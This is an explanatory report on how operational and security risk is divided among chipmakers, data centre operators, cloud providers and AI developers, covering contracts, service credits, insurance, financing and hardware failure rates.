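# Who Is Responsible for Risk in the AI Compute Supply Chain: Chips, Networks and Data Centres

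## The companies behind AI compute, and four meanings of responsibility

The AI compute supply chain consists of the companies that design, make, connect, house, power and rent out the processors that run artificial intelligence. "Compute" means both processing power and the hardware that supplies it. AI needs compute for training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, and for inference, in which the trained model answers requests. Both run on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for video games.

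Almost no company owns the whole supply chain. So when a model goes offline, or someone uses rented chips to hack into a bank, several companies will have supplied or run the equipment, and which of them is responsible depends on what "responsible" means.

### From chip design to AI model

The supply chain starts with chip designers, which develop the circuits, write the software that drives them and usually own no factories. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites a 2025 estimate that Nvidia has over 80% of the market for AI GPUs. The estimate excludes chips that Google, Amazon and others design for themselves.

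Foundries manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which used data from the research firm TrendForce. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) uses the same data and puts Samsung second at 5.9% and China's SMIC third at 5.4%. These shares include chips for phones and many other products. TSMC's share of AI accelerators alone is probably higher, since its leadership claimed in 2024 that TSMC technology went into 99% of them. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only company that sells machines able to print the finest circuits.

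An accelerator also needs memory beside it to feed it data. Three firms make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that AI chips use. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK hynix at 50% of second-quarter revenue, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% (rounding takes the total to 101%). China's CXMT is a fourth sizeable supplier in the wider memory market, with a 9% share in the third quarter according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor cut, mount and test finished chips, though TSMC increasingly does this itself for AI chips.

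Server makers such as Foxconn put the packaged chips into racks. Network equipment makers supply the switches through which thousands of accelerators exchange data during training. Network operators carry traffic between buildings and out to users, over land fibre and undersea cables. According to the OECD, the five largest digital firms used under 10% of undersea cable capacity before 2012 and 69% in 2021, and they now finance and own many of the cables.

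A data centre developer finds the site and constructs the building, and an operator, often the same company, runs it. Electricity comes from the public grid or on-site generators. A cloud provider fills the building with servers, which it owns or leases, and rents out their computing power remotely. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has 26% of the $167.7 billion quarterly cloud market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, based on figures from Synergy Research Group. Firms that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds. The best known, CoreWeave, has 2% of the market, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). The last company in the chain is the AI developer, which trains a model or offers it to the public.

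So the market is most concentrated near the chip factories and less so closer to the customer. An earthquake in Taiwan could delay nearly everyone's chips, while the loss of any one cloud provider would leave most of the market running.

| Company | What it physically controls | What it can ordinarily see further down the line |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The design, the chip's built-in software, and which buyers get scarce chips | Its direct customers and their orders; seldom where a resold chip ends up |
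| Foundry | The factory and the wafers in it | The full layout of the chip and the quantity ordered |
| Memory and packaging firms | Memory stacks, assembly and testing | Volumes and specifications |
| Server maker | Assembly, the server's own control software, shipping | The buyer, the delivery address, the faults customers report |
| Network equipment maker | Switches and the software on them | Sales and repair requests |
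| Network operator | Cables and routes | Where traffic comes from and goes to, and how much; rarely its contents, which are mostly encrypted |
| Data centre operator | The building, doors, cooling and power distribution | Electricity draw, heat, who comes in |
| Electricity supplier | Generation or the grid connection | The site's total demand |
| Cloud provider | The servers and the customer accounts, including the power to cut a customer off | Who pays, which chips they use and for how long; ordinarily not the work itself |
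| AI developer | The model and the rules for its users | Requests and answers, as far as its privacy terms allow |

Each firm knows its own customer fairly well but hardly anything about that customer's customers. A data centre operator's staff work beside the machines, yet they may know less about what the machines are doing than the cloud provider's billing staff. Electricity use gives them some indication, because thousands of chips working in step on one training job draw power differently from a hall full of small unrelated jobs.

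Outsiders can learn more about giant data centres than about what cloud providers keep in their many ordinary sites. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of these giant sites from satellite pictures and permits, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that this works because the chillers are too big to hide. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten specialists in 2023 and 2024, including three from the largest cloud companies, and none could or would say how many GPUs were in any location.

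### Units of computing and power

Engineers measure a chip's performance by how many floating-point operations it can complete in a second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, can complete at most about 2,000 trillion a second when each number takes up only 8 bits.

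FLOP without "per second" measures the total arithmetic a job needs, and it relates to FLOP per second as miles relate to miles per hour. Half a million H100s running at full speed would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in about 28 hours. Real runs take much longer, because chips wait for data from one another and because training mostly uses longer numbers, which are slower to process.

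Analysts compare mixed fleets of chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI does this by dividing each chip's top 8-bit speed by the H100's. The result is rough. Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn that hardware which excels at one task may do much worse at another, so chips with equal FLOP counts may not be equally useful.

The industry sizes data centres in megawatts, which measure how much electricity a site draws at any moment. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt, and New York City's demand peaks at about 11 gigawatts. Some companies quote only the power that reaches the computers, while others quote the total, including cooling and lights, and the gap is large. The developer of a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, gives 1.4 gigawatts of computer power, from which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates a total of about 2 gigawatts. Power is also a loose guide to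 computing capacity. The 1.2-gigawatt campus in nearby Abilene should hold 1.0 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects 3.6 million for the newer Shackelford campus, roughly twice as much computing per watt.

### One cluster, many companies

Abilene is a good example of the supply chain. It is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme that involves OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), the cloud provider Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

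The land belongs to Lancium, an energy company. Crusoe and Lancium (2026) described how they divide the work when they announced a second campus on the same pattern: Lancium owns the land, secures the grid connection and manages the energy, while Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data centre. Crusoe shared the cost of the buildings with the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure through a $15 billion joint venture (Crusoe, 2025). JPMorgan Chase arranged the construction loans, according to *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis.

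The lawyers say that one Fortune 100 "hyperscaler", a very large cloud company they do not name, has the entire campus on a long lease. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe signs $3.4bn joint venture with Blue Owl*, which covers the first two buildings, repeats earlier reports that the tenant is Oracle. This fits with Epoch AI's finding that Oracle owns the computer hardware. OpenAI runs its models there as Oracle's customer and owns neither the buildings nor the chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that four of the eight buildings were operating, with 0.6 gigawatts of power and half a million H100-equivalents.

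Responsibility for electricity at Abilene is divided. Lancium manages the energy side, according to the two firms, and the Texas grid supplies part of the power. But Crusoe obtained the permit for a 360-megawatt gas plant on the site and bought the turbines, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by the energy-project tracker Cleanview. After a blackout, people would have to work out whose power had failed before they could argue about fault.

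The companies involved in a site can also change. OpenAI and Oracle once planned to expand at Abilene, but Microsoft took the extra site and will own the chips in it, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026). Elsewhere, OpenAI has leased directly from a landlord, as Deutscher (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*.

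Google's arrangement is quite different from the one at Abilene. Google designs its own accelerators, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), runs its own data centres, rents them out as a cloud provider, trains its Gemini models in them and has paid for an undersea cable to link its American and European sites. If a Google cooling plant fails and Gemini stops, there may be no landlord or outside cloud provider to blame. Amazon comes close to this, since its Annapurna Labs designs chips for its own data centres, which Amazon Web Services rents out. But a leading user, the AI developer Anthropic, is a separate company in which Amazon has invested billions. Neither company owns a foundry, so both depend on an outside manufacturer to make their chips.

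Companies that combine several roles can also separate them again. Google now sells TPU systems to other data centre operators, and IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) mentions supply deals through Oracle and Crux AI. In those operators' buildings, Google has roughly the same role as Nvidia at Abilene. Developers have moved up the chain. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported that Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had entered the top ten cloud companies for the first time. A label such as "cloud provider" therefore describes a company's role in a particular building or deal, and the same company can have a different role elsewhere.

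### Two families of risk

Operational risk is the risk that compute stops working, breaks or catches fire, or that someone cuts it off. If the chillers at a large site fail on a hot afternoon, the servers soon shut themselves down to avoid damage, and every service running on them stops.

Safety and security risk is the risk that someone uses compute to do harm or steals the models and data on it, or that an AI system acts outside the limits its owners set. Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from a rented server. Every machine keeps working, so the theft may go unnoticed for months, whereas people notice an overheated hall within minutes. Whether anyone detects the theft depends on who can see what. The two kinds of risk overlap, since a saboteur can attack a chiller.

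### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about responsibility in this chain often mean different things by the word. Sometimes they mean that a company had the power to prevent the harm, whatever any document says. Sometimes they mean that it made a promise in a contract, which in general only the parties to that contract can enforce. (Cloud contracts usually divide security by a "shared responsibility model", under which the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it runs there.) Sometimes they mean liability, the obligation to compensate someone for a loss, commonly after a court ruling or a settlement. And sometimes they mean a duty to the state, such as a duty to report an outage or to refuse to export certain chips. A regulator can punish a breach of that duty even when nobody was harmed.

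An invented case shows how the four meanings differ. A hospital uses an AI service that moves brain scans with suspected strokes to the top of the queue. An AI company sells the service and runs it on servers rented from a cloud provider. The cloud provider keeps those servers in a hall run by a data centre operator, which cools the hall with pumps from an outside manufacturer. One night in July a pump seizes. The standby pump, which the operator has not tested for a year, does not start. The hall overheats, the servers shut down, and the hospital loses the service for six hours. A stroke patient waits too long and suffers lasting damage.

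The operator had the most direct power to prevent this, since a routine test would have exposed the dead standby pump. The AI company's contract with the hospital guaranteed that the service would run 99.9% of every month, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime. Suppose a court then traces the failure to a flaw in the seized pump's casting and orders the pump's maker to compensate the patient. Suppose also that the government lists the cloud provider as an essential service and requires it to report serious outages within a day, but the provider takes a week to report this one. The regulator then fines the provider.

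That makes four companies, and what they had promised did not always match what they could control. The AI company gave a guarantee about machinery it had never seen. The operator could have fixed the problem in an afternoon but had promised the hospital nothing.

One fair objection is that the operator should not be the only party named under "power". The cloud provider could have kept a second copy of the service in another building, and the hospital could have had a doctor check the queue by hand. Several parties nearly always have some power to prevent a harm, in unequal amounts and at unequal cost, which is one reason people write contracts and laws instead of relying on that power. If a single company had run the model, the cloud and the hall, it would have held the power, the promise and the duty to the state, and only the pump maker would have been outside it.

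## How contracts and insurance divide the risk

A company in the AI compute supply chain usually has contracts only with its direct suppliers and customers. A cloud provider, for example, has one contract with its landlord and another with the AI developer, but the landlord and the developer may never have dealt with each other. Each contract settles which of the two companies loses money when something goes wrong, but the terms of one contract often don't match those of the next.

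### Five kinds of agreement

The buyer of an accelerator usually gets a warranty, the seller's promise to repair or replace a chip that fails within a set time. The seller does not usually pay for the computing the buyer loses while waiting. The buyer can claim compensation for late delivery only if it negotiated that right, which is hard when demand for the chips is high. Leases can be even less flexible. Anthropic has equipment leases worth about $161.2 billion with the chip company Broadcom, and neither side can cancel them unless there is a default, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a draft of Anthropic's share prospectus.

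Under a data centre lease, the tenant typically starts paying when the landlord hands over a hall with working power and cooling. It then pays for many years, whether or not its servers are busy. Chips go out of date much sooner than buildings. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Anthropic will need three more rounds of chips for those sites, or will have to find someone else to take the power.

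A colocation customer rents space and brings its own servers. The operator promises electricity and a temperature range, and reduces the bill if it fails to provide them. The customer is responsible for faults inside the rack.

In a cloud agreement, the provider owns the servers, so it has to fix them. The provider and customer split responsibility for security under the shared responsibility model. For example, CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, which CoreWeave published with some figures blacked out, requires CoreWeave to keep its safeguards up to industry standards, encrypt data and notify Meta of any breach by a fixed deadline. Meta is "solely responsible for the activity that occurs on its account", and for any unauthorised access to that account. So if a thief copies a model using a stolen Meta password, Meta bears the loss, but if the thief gets in through a security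 flaw in CoreWeave's network, CoreWeave may have broken the agreement. CoreWeave can also suspend the service for emergency maintenance or to protect its network, "without incurring obligation or liability".

AI developers mostly sell to the public on standard terms and negotiate separately with large customers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has bound itself to its suppliers for years, while its own customers can leave at any time.

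The usual division looks roughly like this, though large customers often negotiate something better:

| Agreement | Downtime | Late delivery | Hardware failure | Security breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware purchase | Buyer | Buyer, unless it negotiated damages | Seller replaces the part; buyer loses the computing time | Mostly buyer; seller usually supplies fixes |
| Data centre lease | Tenant, less any rent reduction | Landlord waits for rent; tenant waits for the hall | Landlord for the building's equipment, tenant for its servers | Landlord for the building if it runs it, tenant for the rest |
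| Colocation | Customer, less a credit | Operator waits for its fee; customer bears the rest | Operator for power and cooling, customer for servers | Operator for the doors, customer for the machines |
| Cloud service | Customer, less a credit | Mostly customer, who pays once it gets the capacity | Provider replaces the part; customer loses work | Split by the shared responsibility model |
| AI developer's terms | User, less any credit | Seldom arises | Developer | Developer for its systems, user for its passwords |

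### One day without 10,000 chips

A service level is the share of each month that a provider promises to keep its service running. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) set it at 99% in a single region, and CoreWeave offers 99.9% to customers who spread their work across several. Google Cloud's *Cloud Run Service Level Agreement (SLA)* sets it at 99.5% or 99.9% for GPUs, and Akamai's *Service Level Addendum* (2026) sets it at 99.99%. In a 30-day month, 99% allows 7.2 hours of downtime and 99.99% allows about four minutes. A provider that misses its service level owes a service credit, which is money off a later bill.

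Few large customers publish what they pay for chips, but SpaceX had to disclose one price before it sold shares. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the deal at more than 220,000 GPUs, or about $7.80 per chip per hour. The true price may be lower, because the deal covers two sites and the chip count may cover only one.

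Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips at that price and all of them go down for 24 hours. The developer loses 240,000 chip-hours, worth $1.87 million, and uptime for the month falls to 96.7%, below every service level above. The *Service Level Agreement* of Atlas Cloud, which rents out GPUs, sets the credit at the number of chips affected times the hours lost. Under that formula, the provider would credit the developer the full $1.87 million in rent.

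The customer has also lost the revenue it would have earned from the chips. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $2.07 of revenue per dollar of computing. At that rate, the idle chips would have brought in $3.88 million.

| | Provider owes a credit | Contract excuses the cause |
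|---|---|---|
| Rent the provider loses | $1.87 million | Nothing |
| Credit the customer receives | $1.87 million | Nothing |
| Revenue the customer loses | $3.88 million | $3.88 million |
| Customer's uncompensated loss | $2.01 million | $3.88 million |

This estimate is rough. A developer with spare chips elsewhere would move some of the work there, and subscribers would keep paying through a one-day outage. If the cluster was training a model, the developer would lose no sales that day, but it would lose any work done since it last saved the model, and the launch would be delayed.

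The customer usually cannot sue for the missing $2.01 million. CoreWeave's credits are the "sole and exclusive remedy" when it misses the service level, and Google Cloud's terms and Voltage Park's *Service Level Agreements* use the same phrase. Spheron, which also rents out GPUs, quotes a similar clause from its competitor Nebius and calls it standard across the industry. CoreWeave's customers must also claim within ten days and supply server logs. A month's credits cannot exceed half the month's bill, so a customer whose cluster was down for the entire month would still pay half the rent.

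Cloud contracts often rule out claims for indirect loss too. Direct loss is the value of the service the customer did not get, and indirect loss is what follows from that, such as a missed product launch. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and its customers agree that neither will owe the other for lost profits or "unavailability of the services", according to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. A liability cap then limits any remaining claims. ConductAtlas' *Aggregate liability cap at 12 months fees paid* quotes the AWS version, under which neither side's liability can exceed the amounts paid "during the 12 months before the liability arose". For the developer above, the cap would be about $680 million, so the exclusion of lost profits matters far more than the cap. A small business that pays $300 a month could recover at most $3,600. Other providers may not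 offer it better terms, since ConductAtlas found caps of this kind on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks.

Credits also depend on how the contract defines downtime. CoreWeave's published terms count an instance as down only when it loses its outside connection or its disks, so a chip that runs slowly or makes arithmetic errors may not count. Atlas Cloud counts each chip that the customer cannot reach, but the chips in a training job wait for one another, so one dead chip can stall all 10,000. If nobody replaced it for a day, the formula would give 24 credit hours, worth about $187, for $1.87 million of idle computing. In practice, engineers swap in a spare and restart the job from its last saved copy, usually much sooner.

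Providers have a decent defence of all this. They cannot tell a customer running a hospital service from one running a hobby project, and if they covered every customer's losses they would have to charge everyone more. The customer knows what an outage would cost it and can pay for a second site. This defence depends on customers having somewhere else to go, and spare capacity on the scale of 10,000 chips can be hard to find at short notice.

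### When neighbouring contracts excuse different events

A force majeure clause excuses a company from performing a contract when events outside its control prevent it. It usually covers events such as storms, wars and government orders, but it seldom excuses anyone from paying money.

Suppose the cloud provider in the example leases its hall for $2 million a month, or about $67,000 a day. A storm cuts the grid supply, and the landlord's generators fail to start. The lease lists grid failure as force majeure, so the landlord owes nothing and the provider still owes rent. The cloud contract excuses the provider only for causes outside its reasonable control. The customer argues that the outage was within the provider's control because it could have checked the generators before signing the lease. If the customer is right, the provider owes it $1.87 million in credits and recovers none of that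 from the landlord.

Suppose instead that the landlord's technician throws the wrong switch. This time the lease entitles the provider to a day's rent back, $67,000. But the provider tells its customer that the mistake was outside its control because an independent company made it. If that argument succeeds, the customer pays $1.87 million for chips it could not use. The landlord, the only one of the three that could have prevented the mistake, pays about a twenty-eighth as much.

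Lawyers try to close such gaps by writing the contracts "back to back", so that both contracts excuse the same events. This is easier for a company that negotiates both at once than for one that took over an old lease. Network connections can leave another gap. If a customer buys its outside connection through CoreWeave on a pass-through basis, a carrier's outage does not count as CoreWeave's downtime, and the carrier's own terms apply.

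In *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*, the barrister Turner (2026) expects arguments over whether power shortages and export controls count as force majeure. He thinks courts will find most of the legal questions familiar, but that the energy, building and technology contracts are distinctive in how closely they depend on one another, so a failure under one can spread to the rest.

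### Paying for computing that nobody uses

Cloud providers and landlords borrow heavily to build, and their lenders want to know that someone will pay. The borrowers therefore ask large customers for take-or-pay commitments, under which a customer pays for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less. According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and make up any shortfall. It can leave the contract only if Amazon commits a material breach, meaning a serious failure to perform, and a one-day outage would probably not qualify.

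Anthropic had total commitments of about $900 billion in November 2026, according to the registration statement it filed before selling shares to the public. The first public version, on 26 October, left the commitments table blank. An amendment on 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* records, and another on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) says "substantially all" of this is for compute and infrastructure. The total leaves out a further $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, which would take it past $1 trillion.

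Of this total, Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest falling between 2031 and 2045. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, so four quarters at that level would bring in roughly $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's bill. Revenue has been growing very fast, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, so it is in no immediate trouble. But its ability to pay in later years depends on customers who have committed to very little future spending. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile.

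Some of the commitments are also less binding than the headline suggests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* notes that some agreements carry termination rights or tie payments to the delivery of capacity. Either side can end the SpaceX deal, which could reach $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. This protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX, which owns a competing AI developer, take back more than 220,000 chips within three months.

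If a developer did stop paying, its suppliers and their lenders would share the loss. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal, agreed in October, in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and what the equipment sells for. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom could have to pay up to about $43 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns that guarantees like this protect individual lenders but concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

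### Power that arrives late

Developers often buy land, borrow money and order chips based on when they expect a grid connection. An article in the National Law Review describes a hypothetical case in which the connection is delayed by several years. The outcome depends heavily on the contract's wording. A utility that "expects" to supply power by a certain date has promised much less than one that commits to a fixed amount by that date. The parties may also disagree about who pays for new lines and substations, or what happens if a regulator changes the connection rules during the project.

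While they argue, the developer may still owe money to its lenders, landlord and customers. If the 10,000 chips in the earlier example sat in boxes for a year, their owner would lose up to $680 million in rent. The chips would also be a year older when switched on, and part of their warranty might have expired. Anthropic listed delayed power connections among the risks in its prospectus.

Utilities face the opposite risk. A utility may build a line for a data centre that then opens late, uses less power than planned or never opens, and its other customers could end up paying for the line through their bills. Households have no say in connection agreements, so a regulator has taken up the issue on their behalf. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission in the United States, ordered the six regional grid operators under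 its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for data centres and other large users.

### What insurers pay for

Insurance can cover some of the losses that contracts leave with the customer. Property insurance pays to repair or replace buildings and machines after sudden physical damage, such as a fire. Business interruption insurance pays for income lost during the stoppage, but normally only if physical damage caused it and only after a waiting period. An owner whose chips all stop because of a bad software update therefore gets nothing from an ordinary property policy. Cyber insurance may cover that loss, usually with a much lower limit.

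A customer can also insure against damage at a supplier's site. The developer that lost $2.01 million in the one-day outage would recover about $1 million under a policy with a 12-hour waiting period, provided that the policy covered the cause. Insurers commonly exclude wear and tear, defective design, war, and failures of the grid beyond the site, although owners can often buy back cover for some grid failures. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, which cover claims by outsiders.

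Delays in getting power to a data centre are difficult to insure. Owners can buy cover for a delayed opening during construction, but the insurer usually pays only when insured damage caused the delay. A delay caused by a transformer fire on site may qualify, but one caused by a utility running three years late with its substation usually does not, because nothing has been damaged.

Very large sites strain the insurance market because one event can destroy so much property at one address. No insurer wants to carry the whole risk, so a broker puts together a group of insurers that each take a share and pass part of it on to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Even then, there may not be enough cover. The $15 billion joint venture at Abilene was for buildings, and the chips inside can cost more than the buildings. Owners often insure only up to the largest loss that engineers consider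 plausible. An owner with $20 billion of property on a campus might buy $4 billion of cover, reasoning that a fire in one hall will not reach the next. But a tornado could hit several halls, and the owner or its lenders would bear any loss above $4 billion.

After an insurer pays a claim, it can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the damage. Landlords and tenants often agree in the lease to waive this right against each other. This avoids lawsuits between them, but it also means that a careless landlord may never pay for the tenant's burnt servers.

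### When lenders take over

Lenders to a data centre usually take rights over the building, the chips or the income from its contracts. If the borrower stops paying, they may be able to sell its assets. They may also have a step-in right, which lets them run the business in the borrower's place and keep its contracts in force. A careful tenant asks the lenders to promise in writing not to evict it while it pays its rent. The hospital from the earlier example, which bought a stroke-scanning service from an AI company, will not have such a promise and may not know who the lenders are.

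Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* describes a financing for Meta's Louisiana campus in which a separate company issued $27.3 billion of debt. Meta leases the buildings and may have to make a capped payment if the leases end and the property has lost too much value. These terms cover how investors get their money back, but not whether a service running in those buildings could continue or move if the financing failed.

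Two earlier failures turned out reasonably well because someone paid to keep the services running. A court ordered the liquidation of UKCloud, a provider to British public bodies, in October 2022. The government supplied £20 million in working capital, and the customers had moved elsewhere by February 2023. Cyxtera, an American data centre operator, entered bankruptcy proceedings in June 2023. Some of its lenders committed up to $200 million, and Cyxtera reported that its sites ran without interruption. The lenders presumably expected to recover more from a working business than from a closed one. They might not do the same for a half-empty data centre with outdated chips.

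An AI service is also harder to move than ordinary files. A customer can export its data but may not be able to recreate what a proprietary model did from the data alone, and a hospital would have to test any replacement before relying on it. That takes money and weeks of work, and by then the AI company may well have no money or time left.

### People who signed nothing

Large companies can protect themselves fairly well by contract. Meta, for example, could negotiate with CoreWeave, choose another supplier or build its own data centre. When both sides know the risks, they can assign each one to whoever can bear it at the lowest cost and adjust the price to match. If everyone affected by the supply chain were in Meta's position, contracts would be almost enough on their own.

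But the patient whose scan waited in the queue and the bank whose attacker rented the chips had no contract with anyone in the chain, and neither got a lower price in return for a liability cap. A cap binds only those who agreed to it, so both may still be able to sue. The companies can agree among themselves who will pay if that happens. The AWS agreement exempts payments under section 7 from its cap, and AWS labels section 7.1 "Indemnification", which generally means a promise to cover the other side's costs when an outsider brings a claim. Such a promise changes which company pays, but the outsider still has to prove the case.

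Service credits also do little for people outside the contract. A provider that owes $1.87 million for a lost day owes the same whether its customer was using the chips to generate cartoons or sort brain scans, so the credit gives it no extra reason to prevent outages that affect the scans.

Outsiders may not learn about a security breach. Under its agreement with Meta, CoreWeave needs Meta's written approval to tell anyone about one, including regulators and the people affected, unless data protection law requires disclosure.

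## Faulty and vulnerable chips and servers

Contracts settle who pays for a bad chip, but someone still has to find and fix it. Chips and servers cause harm when they break, when they keep running but miscalculate without warning (called silent data corruption), or when they have a security flaw that lets an intruder in. The company that notices the problem often can't repair it.

| Problem | Who usually notices | Who can repair it |
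|---|---|---|
| A part breaks | The cloud provider or data centre staff, through monitoring software | The provider swaps the part; the server maker or chip designer supplies a new one, usually under warranty |
| Silent data corruption | The AI developer, when training results look odd | The provider removes the machine; only the designer, foundry or memory maker can change the design or the factory tests |
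| Security flaw | Often an outside researcher | The company that wrote the code fixes it; the server maker may have to adapt the fix; whoever runs the machine installs it |

### How often large clusters break

Meta has published some of the most detailed recent figures. Its 2024 report on training Llama 3 covered 16,000 GPUs, and Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a recurring job on twice as many. They recorded 678 unexpected interruptions and sorted them by cause. The rate was 2.3 a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day across the cluster, assuming the usual eight GPUs to a server.

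Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The high-bandwidth memory beside the GPU was the largest single cause, with 155. Devices plugged into the server's internal connections caused 122, faulty arithmetic in the GPU itself 50, and the cooling system only two. The chip designer buys in the memory, though some of the faults may lie in the packaging that joins it to the GPU. When the job stopped, neither the memory maker nor the packaging firm was present, and Meta's engineers had to find the faulty machine themselves.

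At 32,000 GPUs, the job still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training despite failures. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate at one every 18 minutes. Each failure stops the whole job, and restarting takes up to 10 minutes. That leaves 44% of the time for training. At the $7.80 per chip per hour estimated earlier for Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, the cluster would waste about $437,000 an hour.

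The 18-minute figure may be too pessimistic for other clusters. If failures rose in proportion to the number of servers, the rate at 32,000 GPUs would imply one about every 50 minutes at 100,000. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites another estimate of one every 30 minutes. With the same 10-minute restart, useful time would be 80% at one failure every 50 minutes and 67% at one every 30. Meta also used its 18-minute figure to argue for its own remedy, which splits the cluster into groups that train separate copies of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts and the others carry on. Meta reports that in a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%. It tested the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated the result.

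Failure rates from elsewhere are hard to compare with Meta's. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 A100 GPUs whose failure rate varied sevenfold over time. According to research cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the newer H100 runs for less than a third as long between memory errors as the A100.

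*DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked 128 second-hand V100 GPUs for a year while they ran a trained model. Only eight of the 58 incidents required new hardware. The study reports an annual device failure rate of 6.25%, but seven of the eight failed parts were ordinary processors and network cards. Only one GPU failed, a rate of under 1%.

These studies also count different things. An interruption may need only a restart, and a machine that staff take out of service may turn out to have no fault. *From Detection to Recovery* lists excluded machines that had confirmed hardware failures alongside slow machines and machines that operators removed as a precaution. A buyer who wants a guaranteed failure rate would first need to agree on a definition of failure with the supplier.

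### Wrong answers without warning

Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong numbers without raising an error, a problem called silent data corruption. During training, thousands of chips combine their results after every step, so one chip's wrong number can get into the shared model.

Silent corruption or invalid numbers caused 37 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's job, roughly one every two days. Meta's engineers traced all 37 to seven of perhaps 4,000 servers. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring values, in a model with 2 trillion, suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers identified the server that held those values and tested it. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a Google estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

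Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that some faults act like harmless noise, while others cause sudden jumps in the model's error or push its values permanently off course. They could undo much of the harm by detecting a suspicious update and redoing the last training step, though their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 2 trillion for the one in Meta's investigation. In tests that deliberately inserted faults into the calculations, *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some large errors fade as training continues, while some small ones bias every later update. A developer may therefore finish training with a slightly worse model and never find out why.

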